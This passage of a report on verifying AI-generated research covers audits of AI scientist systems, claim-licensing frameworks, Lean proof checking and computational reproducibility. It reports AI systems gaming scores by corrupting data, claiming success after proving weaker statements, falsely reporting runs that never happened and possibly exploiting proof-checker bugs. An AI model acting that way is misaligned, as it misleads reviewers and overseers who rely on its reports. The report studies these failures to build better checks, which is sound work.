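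| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

The score check covers only 12 papers per system because the score on one problem depends on hardware speed. AI Scientist-v2 was a poor fit for these tasks, so Meng and colleagues advise against comparing it with the other systems on rule-breaking or on whether the method matched the code.

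ScientistOne did best in the audit, but its own team designed it, and the system runs similar checks on its drafts before finishing them. The result shows that a system built to keep evidence can pass checks on evidence, but not that ScientistOne's research is better in other ways.

In one problem, the program had to rearrange a table so that a language model could process it more efficiently. DeepScientist, AI-Researcher and ScientistOne each produced a program that moved values into the wrong columns, which raised the score but corrupted the table. Five AI judges examined each program, and a violation counted only if at least three voted for it. AI-Researcher's program met that threshold. DeepScientist's received two votes and ScientistOne's received one, so both wrongly passed.

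Meng and colleagues disclose this, and their figures suggest a better criterion. Of the 45 papers from the three systems with no recorded violations, only five received any votes, so a person could easily have read all five.

A criterion should also specify what happens when the records are insufficient to judge a claim. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, use three verdicts: supported, drifted (the claim conflicts with its evidence) and unverifiable. They later reassessed 198 unverifiable records, using GPT-6 Astra with web access to look for more evidence. Of these, 135 were found to be supported, 35 had drifted and 28 remained undecided. When a record is missing, it is therefore sensible to withhold acceptance and send the claim back to the author, but not to call it false.

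### Stating what the evidence licenses

The drug paper could pass every check so far and still claim too much. The images may be genuine and the 40% figure correct, but the abstract refers to liver scarring even though nobody has examined a liver.

The central formula of Li's framework, E ⊩ C with the subscripts D and V, means that evidence E licenses claim C in field D, as judged by evaluator V. The field matters because a computer-checked proof can establish a theorem but cannot show that a drug is safe. The evaluator matters because the same images are stronger evidence once an outside laboratory has measured them. A true claim may still lack the evidence to license it, and new evidence may overturn a licensed claim.

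To apply the formula, the field compares what the claim requires with what the evidence supplies. Li lists seven things to look at on the evidence side:

- how directly the test bears on the claim
- how independent it is of the system that produced the claim
- whether the result can be reproduced
- how large the effect is
- whether the test identifies a cause
- whether the result extends to other settings
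- what negative results exist

The evidence licenses the claim only if it covers what the claim requires.

If a field can agree on a scoring scale, it can subtract the score of the evidence from the score the claim requires. Suppose that a claim about treating patients requires six points and a cell experiment supplies two. Li calls the four-point gap "epistemic debt". Researchers can close the gap by collecting more evidence or by claiming less, for instance with a weaker verb or a claim limited to cultured cells. If the evidence exceeds what the claim requires, the debt is zero. Li offers the score as an aid to diagnosing such gaps and warns against treating it as a universal measure of evidence.

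Li also asks authors to pair each licensed claim with a "non-claim", a stronger statement that the evidence does not license. For the drug, the pairs change as the evidence grows:

| Evidence | Licensed claim | Stronger claim that remains unlicensed |
|---|---|---|
| A rationale from the literature | The AI system proposed the drug, and published findings make the idea plausible | The drug affects the cells that produce scar tissue |
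| One cell assay | At the tested dose, the drug lowered collagen in this laboratory's cells | Other laboratories would find the same effect |
| An independent replication of the assay | The effect on this type of cell does not depend on one laboratory or one batch | The drug reduces scarring in patients |
| A successful clinical trial | The drug reduced scarring in patients like those enrolled, by the measure fixed in advance | The drug prevents deaths, helps in other liver diseases or works by the proposed mechanism |

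Replicating the experiment strengthens the claim about cells, but does not show that the same result holds in people. Interferons, a group of immune signalling proteins, reduced fibrosis in cell cultures but failed in the clinic, according to *Pharmacological Intervention in Hepatic Stellate Cell Activation and Hepatic Fibrosis*.

The review *Liver Fibrosis* suggests one reason for such failures: a drug may inhibit the cells that produce scar tissue while promoting scarring through other liver cells. It recommends testing drugs in two or three complementary models of the disease. Animal tests would still not be enough to support the claim about patients. *Metabolic reprogramming in fibrosis-related diseases* notes that antifibrotic drugs that worked in preclinical models have often disappointed in human trials, perhaps partly because the disease develops much faster in animals than in people.

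Even a claim supported by a clinical trial should name the measure the trial used. According to *Targeting Hepatic Stellate Cells for the Prevention and Treatment of Liver Cirrhosis*, researchers have yet to agree on the best clinical endpoints, the outcomes used to judge whether a treatment worked. "Reduced scarring" could therefore refer to scar tissue in a biopsy in one trial and a blood test result in another.

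Li also offers a general ladder of seven levels, from a bare hypothesis to a claim about practical use. It fits the drug less well than the table does, because it puts evidence of a causal mechanism below evidence of practical use. A trial could show that the drug helps patients even if nobody knows how it works. Li presents the ladder as a template for each field to adapt, and drug research would have to change it quite heavily.

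In a real case similar to the invented one, Google's Co-Scientist, an AI system that generates hypotheses, recommended drugs for liver fibrosis. *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* describes laboratory tests of these drugs in organoids, tiny clusters of several kinds of human liver cells. Two of the drugs had significant antifibrotic activity, including vorinostat, which is already approved for treating cancer. These tests support a claim about organoids, and the abstract's phrase "a potential new generation of liver fibrosis treatments" goes only slightly further.

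In its public account, Google DeepMind (2026) says that vorinostat blocked 91% of a damage response that can drive scarring. This is accurate, but the 91% refers to changes in how the cells package their DNA, and a hurried reader could take it to mean 91% less scarring. For this reason, Li distinguishes the literal claim from the implied one and wants the evidence to support both.

Claims about who chose the drugs need the same care. Google DeepMind's account describes the candidates as "selected by Co-Scientist", while *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* adds that human experts selected the three top-ranked hypotheses that the work pursued. The claim "our AI system discovered" in the invented abstract would need to be supported by a list of all the candidates and a note of who narrowed it down.

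### Keeping the records

*Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes that an AI agent's records should include more than a log of prompts and commands, which is not enough for later checking. They should also include every candidate result and the steps that produced it, the evaluators' verdicts, the decisions to select or drop a candidate, any human intervention, and the link between each claim and its evidence. For the drug paper, that means keeping records of the drugs the AI system rejected and the dishes the laboratory excluded.

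Keeping everything is the safest policy when the files are small. If the images are too large to store forever, the laboratory could delete them after a fixed period and keep their checksums, short codes computed from each file's contents that would differ if the file were altered. An image can't be recovered from its checksum, but the laboratory could use the checksum to test whether a copy found later matches the original.

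The retention period should reflect how long people will rely on the claim. In the United States, the federal misconduct regulation generally applies only to conduct within six years of an allegation, which makes six years a reasonable minimum. Evidence for a result that supports a medical guideline may need to be kept much longer.

Public access lets people check the files even if the editor would never have thought to ask them. It is unsuitable for identifiable patient data and some commercial or hazardous material, which can go to an archive that admits only approved checkers. "Available on request" is the weakest arrangement, because the author decides who may look and may have lost the files by the time somebody asks.

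### Granting exceptions

Some honest authors cannot supply the usual evidence. A second team cannot observe a past volcanic eruption, and a hospital may refuse to release its records. A journal can publish a list of acceptable reasons for missing evidence, which is quick and treats authors alike, or decide case by case, which handles unexpected reasons better but may favour famous or persuasive authors. A short list with an appeal to an editor would combine most of the advantages. Under any of these systems, someone other than the author should decide, preferably before the results are known, and the paper should state what is missing.

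A paper that relies on an exception should normally make a weaker claim as well. If the drug laboratory cannot publish its images but lets an outside scientist measure them on site, the original claim can stand. If it has lost the images, the paper should say that the laboratory reported a fall in collagen that nobody else can now confirm. Otherwise, the exception would leave in place the epistemic debt that Li describes.

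A completed requirement for the drug's cell experiment might look like this, with invented thresholds:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The drug lowers collagen in cultured human liver cells |
| Type | Conclusion, resting on a number and a method |
| Evidence object | Images of every dish, the key that links dishes to treatments, the measurement script, the notebook and the cell survival counts |
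| Checker | A scientist outside the laboratory who does not know which dishes received the drug and did not use the paper's AI system |
| Acceptance criterion, dated before the experiment | Collagen at least 25% lower than in untreated dishes, in cells from at least three of four donors, with cell survival no more than 10% lower |
| Licensed claim if it passes | At the tested dose, the drug lowered collagen in cells from most of the donors tested |
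| Unlicensed claim | The drug reduces scarring in patients |
| Records | All evidence objects, in a public archive for ten years |
| Exceptions | The editor may restrict access to protect donors' privacy, and the paper must say so |

### Which of the published schemes is ready to use

Of the three main schemes, only Chain-of-Evidence has been tested substantially, and the test was narrow. All 75 papers concerned computing problems with an exact scoring program. The audit checked whether references existed, but not whether they supported the text or whether the conclusions were sound. People reviewed the papers that failed the checks on scores, rules and references, but nobody systematically looked for faults in the papers that passed, so the true failure rates are probably higher.

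Blueprints exist as working software, but their benefits are still untested. Li's framework is a proposal with a computer simulation, but Li chose all the simulation's values to illustrate the ideas, so the simulation provides no evidence that the framework works.

For the drug abstract, Chain-of-Evidence would trace the 40% to the images, but an audit like Meng and colleagues' could still pass "reduces liver scarring". A blueprint would show the assumption that connects the result in the dish to the liver, and leave the reviewer to judge it. Li's framework would reject the claim about scarring, provided that liver researchers had already agreed what such a claim requires. Li leaves reaching that agreement, the hardest part of the job, to each field.

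Wang and colleagues tested a system, XCIENTIST, that specifies in advance what each stage of a project must implement, compare and produce. Separate validators inspect the output before the next stage begins. This was useful in a traffic forecasting project that planned to add corrections to an existing model. The first version replaced the model instead, so its score didn't measure the effect of adding the corrections. Later versions restored the original model.

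In an audit of claims about sources, implementation and results, 26 of XCIENTIST's 362 records (7%) were unverifiable, compared with 172 of 344 (50%) for three other systems. Confirmed conflicts between claim and evidence were rare, with three for XCIENTIST and 14 for the other systems, so most of the benefit came from better record-keeping. The comparison is rough because XCIENTIST's team audited its own system and each system was judged on its own claims. It also cannot show which part of XCIENTIST made the difference.

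A journal starting now could require traceable records for numbers and methods, where the evidence is best, and ask authors to add one sentence stating what their results do not show. Writing that sentence takes a few minutes and needs no new software. Blueprints would be worth trying on papers with long arguments, with half the reviewers working from the paper alone so that the journal could learn whether the extra work is worthwhile.

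## Mathematics: what a machine-checked proof settles and what a person must still read

In the drug example, a person had to decide how large a fall in collagen would count as a pass, and someone else might have chosen differently. A formal proof needs no such threshold, because a program can check whether each step follows from the ones before it. No other discipline has such a strict acceptance criterion. But the program checks only whether the proof establishes a particular formal statement, and a person must still check whether that statement means the same as the theorem in the paper.

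### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. It appeared in 2013, and Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) presents it as a way to spare mathematicians the repeated checking of their own work. A theorem in Lean looks like this:

```
theorem twin_primes : ∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p q : ℕ,
    N < p ∧ N < q ∧ p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p ≠ q ∧ (p - q)^2 ≤ 4 := by
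  sorry
```

∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there exist", ∧ means "and", and ℕ stands for the natural numbers, which in Lean start at 0. In ordinary mathematical notation, this would be the twin prime conjecture: beyond any number N there are two different primes no more than 2 apart.

*The Math Is Haunted*, a beginner's introduction to Lean, explains that the word `sorry` stands in for a proof that nobody has finished. Lean still compiles the file, with a warning, so a mathematician can sketch a long argument first and fill in the missing proofs later.

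Whether a finished proof comes from a person, a search program or an AI system, Lean converts it into a fully detailed version called a proof term, and a small program called the kernel checks that term step by step. *Lecture 14* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), a set of notes from an MIT course, describes this as a trusted kernel checking untrusted proof terms. An AI system can guess freely while it searches, because the kernel rejects any proof that contains a wrong step.

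Most proofs build on Mathlib, a shared library of about 2.5 million lines that human experts have reviewed. It already defines prime numbers and proves that there are infinitely many, so new proofs can reuse that work.

Every proof rests on axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three. `propext` makes two statements equal if they imply each other. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any nonempty collection. `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat related objects as equal, such as the fractions 1/2 and 2/4. An author can also declare a new axiom, which might be the result the paper claims to prove. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and any leftover `sorry` shows up in the same list.

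### Four criteria, applied to the Riemann hypothesis

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who has led a project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, set out what to ask of a Lean proof in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). There are four criteria:

1. The formal statement matches the theorem that the author claims.
2. The code compiles.
3. The code proves that statement.
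4. The proof is valid, which means that the kernel accepts it.

Buzzard was writing about OpenAI's October 2026 release of 722 mathematics papers, 290 of which came with Lean code. For about 38 of those 290, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered everything. A journal that asked only whether a paper "comes with Lean code" would not have noticed that the main theorem was missing from the code.

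Eight days after Buzzard's post, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note that did not contain the argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), going through Buzzard's criteria one by one. Andrew Sutherland of MIT lists the individual checks on a web page, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

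The statement of the Riemann hypothesis came from Mathlib. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of the primes. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other complex numbers. The hypothesis is that these other zeros all have real part 1/2. In Mathlib's version, if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2. A number theorist can compare this version with the usual statement in a minute.

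The formal statement excludes 1, even though the zeta function has no value there, because Lean gives every function a value everywhere. Nobody had chosen the value at 1. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, recounts that Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed that an early version of the statement would have been false, for a reason unrelated to primes, if that value had happened to be zero. Two other mathematicians showed that the value is about −0.98, and the current version excludes 1 anyway.

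All 175,187 modules, or files of code, compiled without errors, and dozens of people reported the same result. Compiling a proof this large can require more memory than a reviewer has. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He declined to make any claim about the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also isolated the code from the rest of his computer, because AI-generated code could in theory delete files.

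The third criterion differs from the first because a file can display the right statement but prove something else, or redefine a term such as "zeta function" along the way. To rule this out, the community wrote a "challenge" file that contained only the statement, with `sorry` for a proof, and imported only Mathlib. A program called Comparator and a second, independent tool then tested whether the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly the one in the challenge, and both found a match. Sutherland also confirmed that 8,322 compiled Mathlib files matched the official copies byte for byte, which ruled out an altered library.

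Lean's reference manual recommends Comparator for any proof that may be "malicious", including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. This is a sensible default for a journal, which cannot know how a submitted proof was produced.

For the last criterion, the proof depended only on the three standard axioms, and several kernels accepted it. The kernels checked an exported file of proof steps, which contains no code that could interfere with the check. Older versions of two kernels declined the proof because they did not support one of its constructions, but a newer version of one of those kernels accepted it. Another kernel hit its step limit on five modules, which passed once Sutherland raised the limit. A requirement should treat a declined proof or a step limit as an unfinished check, because only a rejection counts against the proof.

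The fastest kernel checked the proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and another took about 28 minutes on 80. Ma's argument that checking cannot keep up when writing takes little effort therefore fails for this step, even for one of the longest proofs ever written.

On November 25 a rewrite of the proof appeared, about 150 times shorter. It proves the same five theorems, including the generalised hypothesis for a related family called Dirichlet L-functions. Six kernels had accepted it by the next day. People looking for the ideas in the proof now have far less to search, though the truth of the theorem did not depend on the rewrite.

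### Bugs in the kernel

The kernel is software too, and a bug could let it accept a false step. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that few serious bugs of this kind were found for many years. Discoveries spiked briefly in 2026 because AI models had become very good at finding these bugs. According to Lean's release notes, some of the bugs also affected proofs checked with Comparator.

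An AI agent that cannot find a proof might look for a bug in the proof checker instead. Breitner, who helps develop Lean, has not yet seen an agent do this unprompted. The risk is still worth guarding against, because agents in other fields have invented data when they had none.

The standard protection is to run several kernels that different people wrote in different programming languages, because a trick that gets a false proof past one will probably fail on another. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean has come with four extra kernels since October and that a single command runs them all.

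One of the four, con-leche, has a machine-checked proof that whatever it accepts holds in a model built from set theory. It therefore cannot accept a false theorem if set theory is consistent and the software runs as written. A compiler bug could still break this guarantee, so Breitner used AI to produce a second version, con-ron, in another language. The argument is somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche.

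Claude wrote con-leche under Breitner's supervision and also worked on the Riemann hypothesis proof, so con-leche alone would have failed the test of independence from the system that produced the paper. But Lean's official kernel and two others older than con-leche also accepted the proof. A kernel bug is now a very remote worry for the Riemann hypothesis proof, though it is a more realistic one for an ordinary paper whose author ran a single kernel once.

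### Statements that are true for the wrong reason

Running more kernels does not help if the formal statement is wrong, as it is in the twin prime theorem above. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers never goes below zero, so 101 − 199 is 0. For N = 100, the primes 101 and 199 therefore satisfy every condition, because (101 − 199)² is 0, which is less than 4. For every N, any two primes above N also satisfy the conditions if the smaller one comes first. A proof of a few lines would pass the kernel and axiom checks but would prove nothing about twin primes. Doing the subtraction in the integers, where 101 − 199 is −98, fixes the statement.

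Buzzard gives an example of a less dangerous mistake. A careless version of Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3 and all the numbers are natural. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Nobody could prove this version, so the author would soon notice the mistake, whereas one that makes a statement easier to prove can go unnoticed.

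Contradictory hypotheses have the same effect. If a theorem about a function assumes both that f(0) = 0 and that f(0) = 1, no such function exists, and any conclusion follows. In a real paper, the contradiction might be between two of twenty conditions. The author can rule out a contradiction by giving one example, checked in Lean, that meets every hypothesis.

Definitions can mislead in similar ways. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) mentions that Lean sets the lower bound of an empty set of real numbers to 0, so an object that does not exist can look well defined. It also cites a translation that changed "odd" to "prime" and still compiled.

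Two of the tests that Eigner and colleagues propose would catch the twin prime mistake. In a literal back-translation, someone turns the code into a plain sentence without looking at the paper. Here the sentence would have to include "p minus q, or zero if q is larger", which reveals the mistake. In a perturbation test, someone changes a number that ought to matter and reruns the proof. If the 4 becomes a 0, the theorem should be false, because two different primes cannot be zero apart, but the short proof would still pass.

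AI systems can run both tests, but Eigner and colleagues warn that two systems may misread a claim in the same way, so their agreement is no evidence that the statement is right. A mathematician should read the final version.

That reading can be long. Buzzard describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions because Mathlib lacks them. Another company, Axiom, has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest definitions carefully.

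He says the best evidence that the classification is stated correctly is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. The proof is good evidence against some mistakes, such as a wrong definition for a group on the list, because the real group would then usually be missing and the theorem would be false. It is weaker evidence against extra entries on the list, because a theorem saying only that every finite simple group is on the list would still be true.

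### Who should write the statement

Anyone can make these mistakes, but they make the job easier for a prover who also writes the statement. An AI agent that has to deliver code that compiles will keep revising the code until it does, and weakening the statement is one way to make it compile.

If other people finalized the statement before the proof existed, nobody can have altered it to suit the proof. This is why Fukui calls the people who wrote and vetted Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis, years earlier, the effective referees of Alpöge's theorem. It also mattered that experts had used the definition and argued about it in public, because age alone would not have been enough, as the trouble with the value at 1 shows.

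The same release also contains statements without that history. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* points out that the line about the zeta function comes from Mathlib, but that the three about Dirichlet L-functions are the release's own. Two of those three use a strict inequality to exclude zeros that do not have real part 1/2, and would be false with "at least" in place of "greater than". The statements are correct, but a careful reader had more to check in them than in the one about zeta.

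A journal can copy this arrangement. If Mathlib or a public collection such as Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures already states the problem, the author should have to prove that version. If not, someone outside the project could write the statement, or at least sign a dated copy of it before the proof is finished, much as the collagen threshold is deposited before the experiment.

### When the written proof differs from the checked one

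Most mathematicians will read the paper and never open the code, but a true theorem can come with a wrong written proof. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a faulty argument for a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for a Lean version of the argument. The argument factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). ChatGPT corrected the mistake without saying so and returned a valid proof, which an author could have taken as confirmation of the faulty argument.

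Bastounis and colleagues found a subtler mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. One lemma in the paper controls m derivatives of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean version needs m + 5, so it is a weaker result. Elsewhere, the paper and the code use different arguments to get different bounds on a pressure term.

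Bastounis and colleagues accept that the theorem still stands, because the Lean proof establishes it using a weaker lemma. They also do not claim that the paper's lemma is false. But a mathematician who wants to use the paper's sharper bound elsewhere has only the written argument to rely on.

They also prove that resolving ambiguity in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result covers every possible text, so it does not rule out usefully comparing one lemma with one piece of code. In their test, GPT-6 Astra found the m + 4 discrepancy in under four minutes, although they had told it which lemma to examine.

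Software can also follow the written proof from the start. *KAPPA* (Wang, 2026) describes AI agents that translate a statistics paper into Lean one result at a time, keeping to the paper's own steps. They compare each statement with the paper before trying to prove it, and name any input they had to assume. Wang tested KAPPA on the original versions of three published papers that were later corrected. In all three, it found the known error at the step identified in the correction. The same language model, working with Lean but without KAPPA's procedure, sometimes proved a narrower statement than the paper's and reported success. The test was small, but the comparison suggests that the procedure matters as well as the model.

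A journal that only wants to know whether a theorem is true can limit its review to the theorem's statement. If it wants readers to learn the method, it should also ask for a list that links each lemma in the paper to its Lean version and notes any differences.

### What human reviewers found in OpenAI's proofs

In August 2026, before the large October release, OpenAI announced ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. An internal model had produced the arguments, helped people prepare the manuscript, and then formalised the results in Lean. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 reviews of individual chapters and found no confirmed error in a main result that still stood.

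A reviewer of Chapter 6, on quantum games, reported a condition that seemed to be the wrong way round, but the error was not in the manuscript. The typeset version had a bar over a symbol, which showed that the condition concerned the probability of failure. Software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar, so the condition appeared to concern the probability of success. Reviewers, including AI reviewers, should therefore work from the author's source files.

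Chapter 8 proves an inequality about the volume of convex shapes. One of its two reviewers asked for minor revision, and the other asked for major revision because several analytic passages were too compressed to check. Neither found a mistake. Since the main result also has a Lean proof, the criticism mostly concerns the written argument, which a reader may be unable to follow even if the theorem is true.

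The reviewers of Chapter 5 thought the proofs were very probably right, but they wanted the chapter to separate its new constructions from the older general techniques it relied on, a distinction that no proof-checking kernel could make.

Later research supported some chapters more than others. Chapter 7 shows that a problem about grids of points is hard to solve even approximately. A later paper proved a stronger version, which implies the original result if the definitions match. Chapter 4 gives an infinite family of counterexamples to a conjecture about groups. Independent work found a single counterexample pair, which is enough to refute the conjecture but does not confirm the infinite family.

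The audit is modest evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki organised the project and contributed to the reviews, so they were partly assessing their own work. Three chapters had only one review, and the 18 documents do not represent 18 independent reviewers. The Lean proofs are much stronger evidence that the formal theorems are true. The reviews are more useful for judging what Lean does not check, such as the exposition and the claims to novelty.

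### Whether checking is enough

Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist who works on mathematics with AI, argues that a kernel should replace the referee in judging correctness. Fukui lists five things journals ask a referee to judge: whether the argument is correct, whether it proves the paper's claims, whether the result matters, whether others can understand it, and who deserves credit. A kernel settles the first, helps with the second, and does nothing for the other three.

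Referees cannot always check a proof completely. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. The proof had some 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computation. After years of work, the referees said they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check all of the computation. Hales and others finished a formal proof in 2014, which settled the matter. Referees do sometimes find a serious gap, as one did in Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but few papers get such good readers.

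Fukui's experience illustrates what formalisation can do for an author. Fukui had written a sixty-page proof that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A journal returned it after a brief look. The reviewer had not searched for a mistake, but thought one very likely and suggested trying Lean.

The proof took cases in increasing order of how many primes of a certain type divide the entries. Lean accepted the cases with up to two such primes. For the rest, the proof required that a certain expression never equal a square number, but the manuscript showed only that the expression was not the square of a polynomial. This does not imply the required claim. For example, t² + 1 is not the square of a polynomial, but at t = 0 it equals 1, which is a square. To continue, Fukui had to state the missing claim as a hypothesis, and then saw that the sixty pages contained no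 proof of it.

The resulting Lean theorem is valid. It depends only on the three standard axioms because the missing claim is a hypothesis in the statement. Someone who looked only at the list of axioms would think the problem was solved, so a person checking the result also has to read the hypotheses.

Many mathematicians think correctness is too narrow a goal. A group of mathematicians and other scholars published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* in June 2026. It has more than 2,600 signatories and the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union. The declaration treats understanding as part of a proof's purpose. It also calls for credit and responsibility to stay with people, and for mathematicians to keep publishing in peer-reviewed venues, using press releases and blog posts only as supplements.

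The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* is already partly out of date on peer review. No journal had refereed the Riemann hypothesis proof when the Lean community certified it, and waiting for one would not have made the theorem any more certain. But the proof is also the best argument for the concern about understanding. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered the mathematics around the argument, and an early guide for human readers runs to 265 pages and still assumes thirteen hypotheses. Until people understand why the proof works, they will find it hard to use its ideas on other problems. Several mathematicians have proposed a public collaboration to write a readable version.

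Credit is also hard to assign, because Alpöge attributes one decisive choice in the proof to Claude. Under the declaration, an AI system could not be an author, but authors should disclose the tools they used. A paper can meet both conditions by naming only people as authors and saying which steps came from the AI.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would clearly be important, but the importance of most theorems is harder to judge. In his guidance on AI solutions to the Erdős problems, a collection of more than a thousand questions from the mathematician Paul Erdős, Terence Tao warns that the problems vary widely in difficulty. Some are very hard, while others have received little attention. A problem listed as open may also have a solution in an old paper that nobody has connected with it. A correct Lean proof could therefore solve an easy problem or repeat a known result, and only someone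 who knows the subject can tell.

Even machine checking depends on people taking an interest in the proof. Dozens of people lent their computers to test the Riemann hypothesis proof within a day, but Buzzard notes that nobody has yet applied all four criteria to many of the October papers. Fukui concedes that an unknown author might not have received the same help. A journal that requires formal proofs should therefore run the checks itself.

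### What a journal could require

Formalisation used to take too much work for such a requirement to be reasonable. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) cites a rule of thumb of forty hours per page of an undergraduate textbook, and assumes that a page of research takes twenty times as long. At that rate, OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper would have taken 132,800 hours of human work. OpenAI verified its proof in 17 hours. The factor of twenty is a guess, and an hour on OpenAI's computers is not equivalent to an hour of a person's time, but even if the estimate is badly wrong, the reduction in work would still be huge.

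A journal could now reasonably require a formal proof for any AI-generated theorem that Mathlib can already state. Where the definitions do not exist yet, as with the Hodge conjecture, it could accept a written proof if a person other than the author has worked through it and says so. The formal proof would support only one of the claims that a mathematics paper usually makes:

| Claim | Evidence object | Checker |
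|---|---|---|
| The theorem is true | The Lean code, a challenge file and the exported proof | Comparator and at least two independent kernels, plus a mathematician who reads the statement and its hypotheses |
| The written proof is correct | The manuscript's source files and a list linking each lemma to its Lean version | A referee, perhaps with software that follows the paper's own steps |
| The result is new | The closest earlier results, with the differences explained | A specialist in the subject |
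| The result matters | The author's case for its importance | The editor and referees |

The rule also needs a clear scope. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), a record of discussions among Lean users, Timothy Chow asks what an "AI system" is, and whether decades of older computer-assisted proofs would stop counting as proofs until a proof assistant had certified them. A journal could avoid defining AI by applying the requirement to any new proof that no person has read in full.

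## Computational research: rerunning the code and testing the comparison

If a kernel accepts a formal proof, the formal statement is true. Rerunning a program establishes much less, because a program can reliably produce a score that means very little. Most machine learning papers claim that a new method beats an older one on a benchmark, a fixed task with a fixed scoring rule. Even if the score is real, the method may have had access to the answers in advance, or the author may have run it twenty times and reported only the luckiest run.

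A checker can look for these faults in seven steps:

1. Obtain the code, the data and the execution logs.
2. Rerun the code.
3. Match every reported number to an output.
4. Check that the test data stayed out of training.
5. Check the choice of benchmark, baseline and metric.
6. Count the runs that the paper does not report.
7. Test the method on data the author never had.

Software can do most of the work up to step 3. After that, the checker increasingly needs to know the field.

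### Obtaining the code, data and logs

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much a checker gains from seeing more than the paper. They studied Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist-v2, two open-source systems that can take a project from idea to finished paper, and looked for four faults:

- choosing benchmarks that are too easy
- letting test data into training, known as data leakage
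- choosing a metric because it flatters the method
- running several experiments and reporting the one with the best test score

For each fault they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it, and asked an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to say which.

| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| Faulty projects caught | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| Sound projects wrongly flagged | 44.3% | 30.0% |

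With only the paper, the model did about as well as chance. Logs and code helped most with data leakage, where accuracy rose from 45.5% to 80.0%, because the code shows how the data is split. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code for research by AI systems.

The improvement matters more than the exact figures. The checker was a 2025 model, and newer models or human experts might do better. The researchers also planted some of the faults by hand, for example by editing the code so that the training data included the test data and then changing the logs to match. Natural faults may be easier or harder to spot than planted ones.

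If one submission in ten had a fault, more than three-quarters of the flags from a checker with these error rates would be false alarms. A flag should therefore lead to review by a person, not to rejection.

The log must come from the computer that ran the code, because an AI system's own account of a run is unreliable. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) searched models' answers for claims that a computer had run a calculation and returned a result. Two experts confirmed that ten answers reported completed runs that had never happened. The search covered only certain wordings, so it cannot show how common such false reports are.

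Experiment trackers can produce suitable logs automatically by recording each run's settings, code version and scores. But as Ding and colleagues point out, a tracker records only what somebody has connected to it, and nothing ensures that the paper matches the record. A journal should also ask for the random seeds, which fix the program's random choices, and for a container, which packages the program with the exact software it needs.

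### Rerunning the code

The most convincing rerun starts on a clean machine and trains the model from scratch. If that costs too much, the checker can load the author's trained model and repeat only the scoring. This confirms the score, but not that the training described in the paper produced the model. A reasonable compromise is to rescore everything and retrain the model for one result, which the journal picks at random after submission.

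Chen, Zhao and colleagues, in *FabScore*, a paper for a 2026 workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, automate much of this work. Their tool, FabScore, gives a paper and its code to a coding agent, which works in four stages:

1. **Claim extraction.** The agent lists every numerical result in the tables and results section, along with the figures. It leaves out settings such as the number of training rounds.
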